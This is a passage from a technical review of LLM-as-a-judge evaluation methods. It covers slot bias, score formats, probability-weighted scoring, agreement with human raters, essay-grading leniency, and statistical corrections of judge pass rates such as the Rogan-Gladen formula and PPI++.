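The tournament produced the fewest ties, but its ranking agreed less with GPT-4's than the ranking from the 0–100 scale did. Part of the reason is slot bias, the judge's tendency to pick a response because it appears as "Response A" or because it appears as "Response B". Similarly, a judge choosing from a list of score options can tend to pick certain positions in the list.

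To measure position bias, Gondara and colleagues had each judge compare 500 responses with their anchors in both orders. They coded the verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). If q is the judge's preference for the response over the anchor and b is its bias towards slot A, the verdict is q + b when the response is in slot A and −q + b when it is in slot B. Averaging the two verdicts gives b.

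For example, if q is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the verdicts are +1.4 and +0.4. Slot A wins both times, even though the judge prefers the response to the anchor.

| Judge | Preference for the response (q) | Bias towards slot A (b) | Tie verdicts when both responses are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 42.3% |

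The negative values of q are expected because the anchors were better than the average response. DeepSeek and Qwen favoured slot B, and Nemotron strongly favoured slot A. When the judges compared a response with itself, only Nemotron showed a clear bias. The other two nearly always called identical responses a tie but still favoured slot B when the responses differed, so passing this test does not rule out slot bias.

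The tournament made the problem worse because it always put the earlier response in the dataset's list in slot A. The first response was therefore in slot A in all its matches, and the last was always in slot B. In prompts with four responses, DeepSeek selected the last one 44.6% of the time and Nemotron selected the first one 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% if position had no effect. The tournament's poor agreement with GPT-4 may be due more to this schedule than to pairwise comparison.

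A better schedule needn't require many comparisons. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in each slot. They then compare all candidates with the leaders from this round.

### Models trained on the selected data

Gondara and colleagues next used DeepSeek's scores to select training data. For each prompt they kept the response with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and then selected the top 10%, 25% or 50% of these. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on each selection. For comparison, they trained it on random responses, on the longest responses and on the full pool. They ran each setting three times, which produced 66 models.

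Four LLM judges compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts against strong reference answers. The table shows how many percentage points each format added to the win rate over random selection when the researchers kept 50% of the data.

| Format | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Grok-4.20 | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | +4.8 | +8.6 | +8.2 | +2.6 |
| 1–5 | +9.9 | +8.7 | +11.0 | +5.4 |
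| 0–100 | +8.0 | +8.8 | +9.1 | +3.8 |
| Anchor | +9.3 | +8.6 | +8.4 | +4.9 |
| Tournament | +6.4 | +5.3 | +5.8 | +4.7 |

Selected data beat random data. The gains for the 1–5 scale, the 0–100 scale and the anchor were statistically significant under all four judges, and the gains for the other two formats were significant under three. Adjusting for the length and formatting of the answers changed each gain by less than 2 points.

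No format had a statistically clear advantage over another under more than one of the four judges. Accept/reject did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of evaluation judge and selection rate, and worse than the 0–100 scale in 11, but most of these gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 to 5 points, and its confidence intervals rule out only differences larger than 6.4 to 11.3 points, depending on the judge. Those limits are about as large as the benefit of selection itself, so the choice of format could still matter a good deal.

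The formats also selected largely different responses. On average, two formats' selections shared 2% of their combined responses at the 10% rate, 6% at 25% and 15% at 50%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 1%, 3% and 7%. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections from this pool can beat random data. They recommend the 1–5 or 0–100 scale over accept/reject, but they base this advice on the ties and the agreement with GPT-4 rather than on the trained models.

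### The most likely score or a weighted average

In all five formats, Gondara and colleagues took the judge's most likely answer. Averaging the possible scores instead, weighted by their probabilities, breaks most ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how much this helps in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Four judges from 2024 scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9. Each response belonged to a pair in which one was known to be better, and a judge earned one point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. The table gives accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark when the judge scored immediately and when it wrote a short explanation first.

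| Judge | Immediate, most likely score | Immediate, weighted average | Explanation first, most likely score | Explanation first, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

The weighted average was more accurate for every judge in the table, and in 92 of 120 cases across all the experiments, including those that compared two responses. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. When the judges scored immediately, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. The weighted averages put 72% and 69% of these pairs in the right order, while guessing would get 50%. That adds about 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, close to their full gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

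Switching to a finer scale, from 1–9 to 1–99, increased ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores from 17% to 20% of pairs and lowered its accuracy to 81.7%. This fits the finding that a 0–100 scale provides only 7 to 10 effective levels, about as many as a nine-point scale if the judge uses all of it.

Probabilities also help when slot bias makes a judge's two verdicts conflict. If a judge picks slot A in both orders, analysts usually record a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead averaged the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

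Newer tests confirm that weighting removes ties, but some overstate the benefit. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score attempts at command-line tasks. Its most likely scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, and its weighted averages never did. In one case, the model scored the same pair of attempts, one correct and one incorrect, 100 times on a 1–5 scale. Its most likely scores favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The weighted averages favoured the correct attempt 69 times and the incorrect one 31 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities contained useful information, but using them also turned many ties into mistakes.

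The developers of some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, withhold these probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities. Accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But they counted ties as wrong, and GPT-5.5's scores tied 10.9% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct would raise GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4% and eliminate the advantage. Wang, Zhang and Choi counted ties as half correct, so this problem doesn't affect their gains.

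*RubricRefine* (2026) left OpenAI's o3-mini out of a similar test because the model's probabilities were unavailable. With three other models on one benchmark, weighted letter grades from A to T consistently picked better attempts at tool-use tasks than the ordinary method did.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its own pairwise verdicts. For Llama-3.1-70B, the conflict rate was 23.3% when they used the most likely score on a 1–5 scale. Weighting the scores by probability reduced it to 17.1%, a 100-point scale alone to 17.9%, and both together to 14.9%. Some of this drop is automatic, because they counted a tied score as a conflict whenever the judge picked a winner in the pairwise comparison. Breaking such ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts.

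They also used the scores to choose preference data for training two small models. Replacing the most likely score on the 1–5 scale with a weighted score on the 100-point scale raised the win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for answer length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points. The scale and the method of reading the score changed together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

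Weighting can also change how lenient a judge appears. If the most likely score is the highest on the scale, averaging in the other possible scores can only lower it, and if it is the lowest, averaging can only raise it. A judge that mostly gives top marks will therefore look less lenient with weighted scores. These experiments measured accuracy and consistency rather than average scores, so the size of this shift is unknown.

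### Reasoning before scoring

In the experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, writing an explanation first usually made scoring less accurate. With weighted averages, immediate scores were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases across single responses and pairs. The explanation seems to commit the judge to one score. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the typical spread of its probabilities was 10% of the scale's width without an explanation and 4% with one. Weighting has little effect when the spread is that narrow. It raised Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy by only 0.3 points after an explanation, compared with 9.2 points when the judge scored immediately.

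Explanations did help the smaller judges when they had to name the better of two responses without scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B was right 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one.

Models trained to reason at length may behave differently. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that Qwen3 judges averaged 84.5 on a multilingual benchmark when they reasoned first and 75.6 when they did not. But training for reasoning does not always make a model a better judge. Wang, Song and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B retrained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted its own pairwise verdicts 58.8% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

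Gondara and colleagues switched reasoning off for all three of their judges, so their tie rates may not hold for judges that reason first.

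## Agreement with people on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Changing the rating scale can affect how closely an LLM judge's scores match people's ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students and the judges agreed most on 0–5 and least on 0–10. The differences were small, however, and half of the human raters seem to account for much of the lower agreement on 0–10.

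The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks. Raters scored the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), the toxicity of a text (ToxiGen), a decision in an ethical dilemma (MoralChoice), the truthfulness of an answer (TruthfulQA), a news summary (SummEval) or a chatbot's response (MT-Bench). All raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could score. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B, all with reasoning switched off.

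### Why intraclass correlation suits the question

An ordinary correlation ignores leniency, so Li, Zhao and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Their version, ICC(A,1), measures the absolute agreement of single raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC(A,1) = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_rest).

V_raters grows as the raters' averages move apart, and V_rest covers the remaining disagreement about particular items.

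Suppose people score four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a judge scores each one 0.2 higher. The Pearson correlation is 1 because the two sets of scores rise in step. The variance between the answers is 0.067, the variance between the raters' averages of 0.5 and 0.7 (V_raters) is 0.02, and there is no residual variance. The ICC for absolute agreement is therefore 0.067/0.087, or about 0.77. The ICC for consistency leaves out V_raters, so it is 1 here. *Evaluating large language models for criterion-based grading from agreement to consistency* reports both versions for essays from an English test.

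An LLM judge's absolute agreement with people suffers when it scores too high overall or when it ranks items differently. In *A condition-aware retrieval-augmented decision support framework for tomato cultivation management*, an LLM judge ranked five systems in the same order as human experts but scored them 0.42 points too high on a 10-point scale. *Criterion referenceability determines LLM judge validity across physics assessment* reports that AI marks for physics essays came close to the human average once the prompt included example essays, but still had almost no relation to which essays people had marked higher.

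The coefficient also depends on how much the items differ. If people give 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the judge again adds 0.2, the judge is just as lenient as before, but the coefficient falls from 0.77 to 0.45. The average error is therefore useful too. Li, Zhao and colleagues define it as the average distance between the judges' mean score and the people's mean score, divided by the width of the scale.

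### Results by benchmark

The table gives the agreement between the two panels' mean scores, with the average error in brackets.

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity) | 0.905 (0.102) | 0.878 (0.114) | 0.928 (0.087) |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 (0.130) | 0.832 (0.147) | 0.834 (0.152) |
| MoralChoice (ethics) | 0.891 (0.095) | 0.843 (0.105) | 0.857 (0.097) |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 (0.157) | 0.404 (0.166) | 0.476 (0.162) |
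| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 (0.100) | 0.463 (0.120) | 0.567 (0.097) |
| MT-Bench (chatbot responses) | 0.517 (0.085) | 0.570 (0.078) | 0.470 (0.092) |
| All 150 items | 0.853 (0.111) | 0.805 (0.122) | 0.840 (0.115) |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement with people on four benchmarks, 0–100 on sentence similarity, and 0–10 on chatbot responses. The 0–5 scale had the lowest average error on only three benchmarks. The pooled errors of the three scales differ by about one hundredth of the scale's range.

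MT-Bench shows why both measures are needed. On 0–5, it has the smallest error of the six benchmarks but also the lowest coefficient, probably because the responses varied little in quality. Pooling all 150 items raises the coefficient because toxic texts and chatbot responses tend to get ratings at different levels of the scale, which adds variation between items. The unweighted average coefficient across the six benchmarks is 0.72 on 0–5, 0.67 on 0–10 and 0.69 on 0–100. These averages are well below the pooled figures, but the scales rank in the same order.

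The judges also agreed less with one another on open-ended work. For summaries rated 0–5, the average of the six judges had a reliability of 0.573, against 0.930 for the average of the twelve people. Averaging more raters raises reliability, but a single judge was still much less reliable than a single person, at about 0.18 against 0.53.

### One judge on three scales

Before comparing judges with people, Li, Zhao and colleagues checked whether each judge scored consistently when the scale changed. They normalized the scores for all 5,497 items in the benchmarks and treated the three scales as three raters. The next table shows the resulting coefficients for three of the judges.

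| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
| ToxiGen | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| MoralChoice | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.921 |
| SummEval | 0.875 | 0.678 | 0.597 |
| MT-Bench | 0.868 | 0.680 | 0.479 |

Consistency was high when the criterion was narrow but lower for summaries and chatbot responses, and it fell most for Mistral-7B, the smallest judge. Li, Zhao and colleagues infer that changing the scale can change how a judge applies the criteria on ambiguous tasks.

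Part of the inconsistency may also be ordinary randomness, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1. The experiment didn't repeat ratings on an unchanged scale, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the MT-Bench responses were also close in quality, the same randomness would lower the coefficient more there than on ToxiGen.

### Above or below the human ratings

The published results don't show whether the judges were lenient or severe on any of the scales, because both measures ignore the direction of the difference. But the judges' overall bias can't be larger than the average error, so in either direction it was at most 0.111 on 0–5, 0.122 on 0–10 and 0.115 on 0–100.

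The judges scored some items higher than people did and others lower. One summary partly attributed a football manager's torn trousers to the wrong manager, and people gave it 1.69 out of 5 while the judges gave it 4.10. A chatbot's answer to a simple investment problem got 4.46 from people and 2.60 from the judges. Li, Zhao and colleagues chose these and four other examples to illustrate large disagreements, so the six can't establish a tendency. The judges scored lower than people in four of them, but one of the four was a toxicity rating, where a lower score is more lenient.

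### How firm is the case for 0–5?

The human ratings moved with the scale too, and the breakdown by gender suggests that this matters.

| Measure | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the six men and the judges | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Agreement between the six women and the judges | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| Reliability of the men's average | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Reliability of the women's average | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
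| Reliability of the judges' average | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

On 0–10, the men agreed less with the judges and with one another. The women's reliability hardly changed, and the judges were slightly more consistent with one another than on the other scales. The weak agreement on 0–10 therefore seems to come more from some of the human ratings than from the judges. In a group of six, one or two people using the scale differently could cause this, so there is little reason to attribute it to gender. Comparing the judges' 0–10 scores with the people's 0–5 ratings would test this more directly. If agreement recovered, the scale would have affected the people more than the judges.

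Li, Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the differences between scales may also be due to chance. By a standard approximation for 150 items, the 95% interval for the pooled 0–5 coefficient is roughly 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the coefficients for both other scales. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports a similarly wide interval, from 0.772 to 0.854, for a judge of clinical summaries. Comparisons between scales are more precise than these intervals suggest because the same items were rated on each scale. But each benchmark has only 25 items, and the interval for MT-Bench on 0–5 is about 0.17 to 0.75, so 0–10 may have had the highest agreement there by chance.

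Across four temperatures, 0–5 had the highest agreement with people, or tied for it, in six of eight comparisons for Llama and Gemini, and Li, Zhao and colleagues regard the order of the scales as fairly stable. But Gemini's agreement with people on 0–100 rose from 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.784 at 1.0. That increase of 0.08 is larger than the pooled gap of 0.048 between the best and worst scales.

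The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On 0–5, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. The advantage of 0–5 also varied by judge. This scale had the highest agreement coefficient for three judges and tied with 0–100 for Llama, but it had the lowest average error for only two.

All six judges are old as of late 2026, and newer judges that reason before scoring may respond differently to the scale. The newer judges tested by Vaugrante and Hagendorff were slightly less biased on 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on 1 to 7, but that study kept the human reference on one scale, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Together they give little support to a general rule that coarse or fine ranges work best. The 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but if an analyst has some human ratings for the task at hand, those are a better guide than the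 ranking of scales.

### One overall grade or several

Research on essay marking shows whether LLM judges mark higher or lower than people, which the three-scale experiment does not. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open-weight judges with human markers on three collections of student essays. In the first, 24,728 essays by American school students each had one overall grade from 1 to 6 (holistic scoring). In the other two, each essay had a separate grade from 1 to 5 for each of several traits, such as cohesion or grammar (analytic scoring). One had 6,482 essays by learners of English, graded on six traits, and the other had 8,487 essays, graded on three.

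Each judge marked the essays using two prompts. The short one gave the scale and named the traits, if any, and the long one also described what an essay needed for each score. The table shows the average difference from the human marks as a percentage of the scale's width, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Overall grade, short | Overall grade, long | Six traits, short | Six traits, long | Three traits, short | Three traits, long |
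|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.8 | −1.0 | −16.5 | −20.8 | −4.8 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | −12.4 | −6.8 | −26.5 | −26.0 | −9.8 | −15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −13.2 | −8.8 | −26.0 | −29.0 | −16.0 | −21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −29.4 | −13.6 | −39.3 | −37.3 | −33.3 | −37.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −29.0 | −22.2 | −34.8 | −31.8 | −27.8 | −32.3 |

All five judges were stricter than the human markers in every condition. Adding descriptions to the numerical scores made all of them more lenient when they gave an overall grade, but stricter when they graded three traits. With six traits, two judges became stricter and three slightly more lenient. Such descriptions therefore have no fixed effect on leniency, even for the same judge.

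Kucia and colleagues suggest that describing many traits at once gives the judge competing requirements and pushes it towards strict marking. The wording of the holistic rubric may also discourage judges from giving a 1, because that score requires "severe flaws" and "pervasive errors", which an ordinary weak essay may not have. This is conjecture, because the experiment did not vary the wording of individual levels.

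Strictness also depended on what the judge was grading. With the short prompt, Llama-3.1-70B marked learners' essays 0.12 points too low for cohesion but 1.04 points too low for grammar, on the same five-point scale. On the three-trait essays, it was slightly generous about content (+0.18) and strict about language (−0.50). Human markers may forgive errors when the meaning is clear. They may also adjust their expectations to the writer's age, level or first language, which the prompt did not give the judge.

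The results can't show that asking for several grades makes a judge stricter than asking for one, because the holistic and analytic grades came from different essays, writers and human markers. To isolate the effect of the format, the same judge would have to give both kinds of grade to the same essays, with human marks of both kinds for comparison.

Kucia and colleagues also asked how many human-marked essays an analyst needs to detect a bias. They started with five and added five at a time until a 95% interval for the average difference excluded zero. For the six-trait essays, five were usually enough. Detecting Llama-3.1-70B's tiny bias on overall grades with the long prompt took 1,460 essays in one part of the data and 515 in the other. Five is optimistic as a general guide. With their method, the interval always excludes zero if all five differences have the same sign, which would happen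 about 6% of the time with an unbiased judge whose errors are equally likely to go either way. Checking again after every five essays further raises the risk of a false alarm. Even when the bias is real, five essays are much better for finding its direction than for estimating its size.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

The rating format can also distort the human ratings that all these comparisons treat as the standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater may consider several ratings reasonable, such as a joke that is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. The usual format, forced choice, makes the rater pick one option. In the alternative, a response set, the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

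An earlier version of the paper sets out how forced choice distorts the result. Leaving aside careless errors, the share of raters who choose "acceptable" is

P(acceptable) = a + f × b,

where a is the share who find only "acceptable" reasonable, b is the share who find both verdicts reasonable, and f is how often this second group picks "acceptable" when forced. People and judges can have the same a and b but different f. The next table works through an invented example for one text, with each judge run many times.

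| | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "unacceptable" is reasonable | Forced choice: "acceptable" | Response set includes "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Judge A interprets the text exactly as people do, but when both verdicts seem reasonable, it picks "acceptable" three quarters of the time, while people pick it one quarter of the time. Under forced choice, it therefore looks 20 percentage points more lenient than people. Judge B's forced choices match the human figure exactly, so an analyst who relies on them would pick judge B, even though, unlike people, it never finds both verdicts reasonable.

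Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings led, in the worst case, to one that performed 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets. This result is about the choice of judge, so it does not measure how much forced choice changes apparent leniency.

A simpler remedy for yes/no questions is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A numerical scale allows intermediate ratings, but their meaning is ambiguous. In the three-scale experiment, people gave an average toxicity of 1.88 out of 5 to a remark that all of a landscaping company's employees were white, while the judges gave it 0. Most people may have found the remark mildly toxic, or the average may combine zeros from people who read it as a plain statement of fact with high scores from people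 who read it as approval of racial exclusion. In the second case, the judges' 0 would match the first group's rating, even though it looks like an error when compared with the average.

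## Comparing systems and correcting for leniency

An analyst with human labels for a sample of answers can measure a judge's leniency and correct the reported pass rate for it. Lee and colleagues propose doing this for correct-or-incorrect verdicts with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

### From the reported pass rate to the true one

Let θ be the share of a system's answers that are truly correct, p the share that the judge accepts, and Se and Sp the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge accepts a share Se of the correct answers, which adds θ·Se to the pass rate. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − Sp of the incorrect answers, which adds (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). Therefore

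p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − Sp) + θ(Se + Sp − 1), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 in a lenient format, and a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 in a strict one. The table shows the pass rates it would report for two invented systems.

| True pass rate | Reported in the lenient format | Reported in the strict format |
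|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| 60% | 65.0% | 50.0% |

For the better system, the formula gives (0.725 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75 = 0.70 in the lenient format and (0.575 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 0.70 in the strict one. Without the correction, the worse system graded leniently (65%) appears to beat the better system graded strictly (57.5%). A developer can make this mistake by comparing a new system's score with someone else's published figure from a different rating format.

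Grading both systems in the same format restores their order but still understates the gap between them. In either format, the true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5, because the measured gap is the difference in θ multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.75 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

### Intervals and the choice of items to label

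A corrected pass rate is uncertain because both the test answers and the labelled answers are samples. Lee and colleagues approximate its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that are truly incorrect and truly correct. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. They also adjust the estimates slightly, for example by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count, so that small samples don't produce overconfident intervals.

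The next table applies the basic formula to the better system, with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones.

| | Lenient format | Strict format |
|---|---|---|
| Reported pass rate, ordinary interval | 72.5% ± 2.8 | 57.5% ± 3.1 |
| Corrected, 100 labelled answers of each kind | 70% ± 6.3 | 70% ± 8.6 |
| Corrected, best split of the 200 | 70% ± 6.2 | 70% ± 7.7 |

J is 0.75 for both formats, but the corrected interval is wider for the strict format. This is because the judge makes most of its mistakes on correct answers when it uses that format, and most of this system's answers are correct.

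Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the shortest interval comes from choosing

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

In the strict format this ratio is about 0.37, so the analyst should label 54 incorrect and 146 correct answers. Because the error rates are initially unknown, the analyst starts with a small pilot, for instance ten answers of each kind, and uses its estimates to allocate the rest. This method assumes that the analyst can find more answers of the kind needed, for example in an existing labelled collection.

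In simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, with 10,000 evaluations per setting, the corrected intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few true pass rates. Lee and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six chatbots tested, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

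An analyst could instead drop the judge and use the human labels directly. In the invented example, 200 randomly chosen answers with human labels would give 70% ± 6.4, about the same as the corrected lenient format. With 100 labels of each kind, even unlimited test answers would narrow the lenient format's interval only to ± 5.1. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for a judge to improve on the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and a judge near that level helps only when the true pass rate is close to 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

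### More than two categories

With several rating options, a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. It records how often items in each true category receive each rating. Multiplying the true shares by this matrix gives the reported shares, so multiplying the reported shares by its inverse recovers the true ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rates conference papers on a six-level scale and favours the middle levels. The table shows average counts over ten runs of 1,000 papers each.

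| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True category | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Judge's rating | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
| After correction | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

The correction removes most of the judge's preference for the middle, but these averages make it look more dependable than it is. The published standard errors imply that in a single run, the corrected count for "weak reject" typically differs from its average by about 37 papers, compared with 11 for the raw count. For that category, one corrected count would usually be further from the true count than an uncorrected one. This happens because the correction has to estimate 30 separate error rates from 200 labelled papers, and a scale from 0 to 100 would require 10,100 rates. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories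 or assuming that the judge seldom misses by more than a few levels.

Long numerical scales need a simpler map from the judge's scores to human ones. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) maps each judge score to the human rating at the same percentile, so a score higher than 80% of the judge's scores becomes the rating higher than 80% of the human ratings. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried to map a cheap judge's ratings of chatbot responses to those of a stronger judge. Adding a constant removed most of the error, and corrections fitted on 600 responses left almost no bias on 600 others. For verbosity, however, the cheap judge's ratings contained almost no information about the stronger judge's, and no map can add that information.

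### One calibration for each format

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the rating format. If an analyst corrects the lenient format's 72.5% with the strict format's error rates, the result is (0.725 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 90%. Correcting the strict format's 57.5% with the lenient format's error rates gives 50%. Both results are 20 points from the true 70%, while the raw figures were off by only 2.5 and 12.5 points, so using another format's error rates can be worse than not correcting at all.

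An analyst who changes the format can reuse the existing human labels by running the judge again on the labelled answers and estimating new error rates. Re-estimating is worthwhile even for changes that look technical. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested software that forces a judge to output a number. The software nearly eliminated unreadable replies for two judges, which had produced 44 and 46 in 320, but caused 92 and 112 for two others. It also changed the distribution of scores.

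A fixed pass mark also depends on the format. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 70. About 69% of answers pass. If a new format lowers every score by 5 points, only 50% pass, although the answers and their order haven't changed. The analyst can use the labelled answers to set a new pass mark. Passing a fixed share, such as the top 30%, also works when a shift preserves the order, but the pass rate then stays the same even if the system improves.

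### Weak judges and few labels

The correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp is close to 1, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. When the sum is 1.1, a one-point error in the reported pass rate becomes a ten-point error after correction. Sums this low can occur in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges were on average no better than a coin toss on safety tests with unfamiliar kinds of text.

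Having few labels makes the problem worse. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated win rates for three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human votes per pair for calibration. The 90% intervals from Rogan and Gladen's formula were almost useless, averaging 76 to 96 percentage points wide.

Chen and colleagues recommend methods that start from the human labels and use the judge only to refine them. One of these, PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, estimates the pass rate as

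θ = h + λ(p − c),

where h is the share of labelled answers that people accept, c is the share of the same answers that the judge accepts, and p is the share of test answers that the judge accepts. Suppose people accept 66% of the labelled answers and the judge accepts 70% of them, but 72.5% of the test answers. The test answers seem slightly better than the labelled ones, so with λ = 0.6 the estimate rises from 66% to 67.5%. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

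On the same votes, PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, about a third as wide as those from the older formula. Two other methods, one based on maximum likelihood, did about as well. But the usual formula gives an interval of 24 to 26 points from 41 to 49 votes without any judge, so the judges added no visible precision. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another maximum-likelihood method, which puts limits on the judge's possible error rates.

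PPI++ needs labelled answers that resemble the test answers in quality, as a random sample would, but Rogan and Gladen's older formula does not. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 50% of the test answers but only 25% of the labelled answers are correct, the simplest version of prediction-powered inference (λ = 1) estimates that 40% of the test answers are correct, while the older formula gives the correct figure of 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula for this reason, since people often label a calibration set once and reuse it.

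But the older formula works only if the mix of error types stays the same, even though the share of wrong answers can change. *Judging the Judges* reports that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that gave the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of underspecified answers. Suppose one in ten wrong answers is underspecified in the labelled set and half are in the test set, with the rest giving the wrong person or thing. The judge's specificity would then be 0.92 in the labelled set but 0.66 in the test set. With a sensitivity of 0.96, a system that is 70% correct would have a raw pass rate of 77% and a corrected one of 79%, so the correction would increase the error. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) accordingly recommends a separate correction for each domain and metric.

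### Leniency that differs between the compared systems

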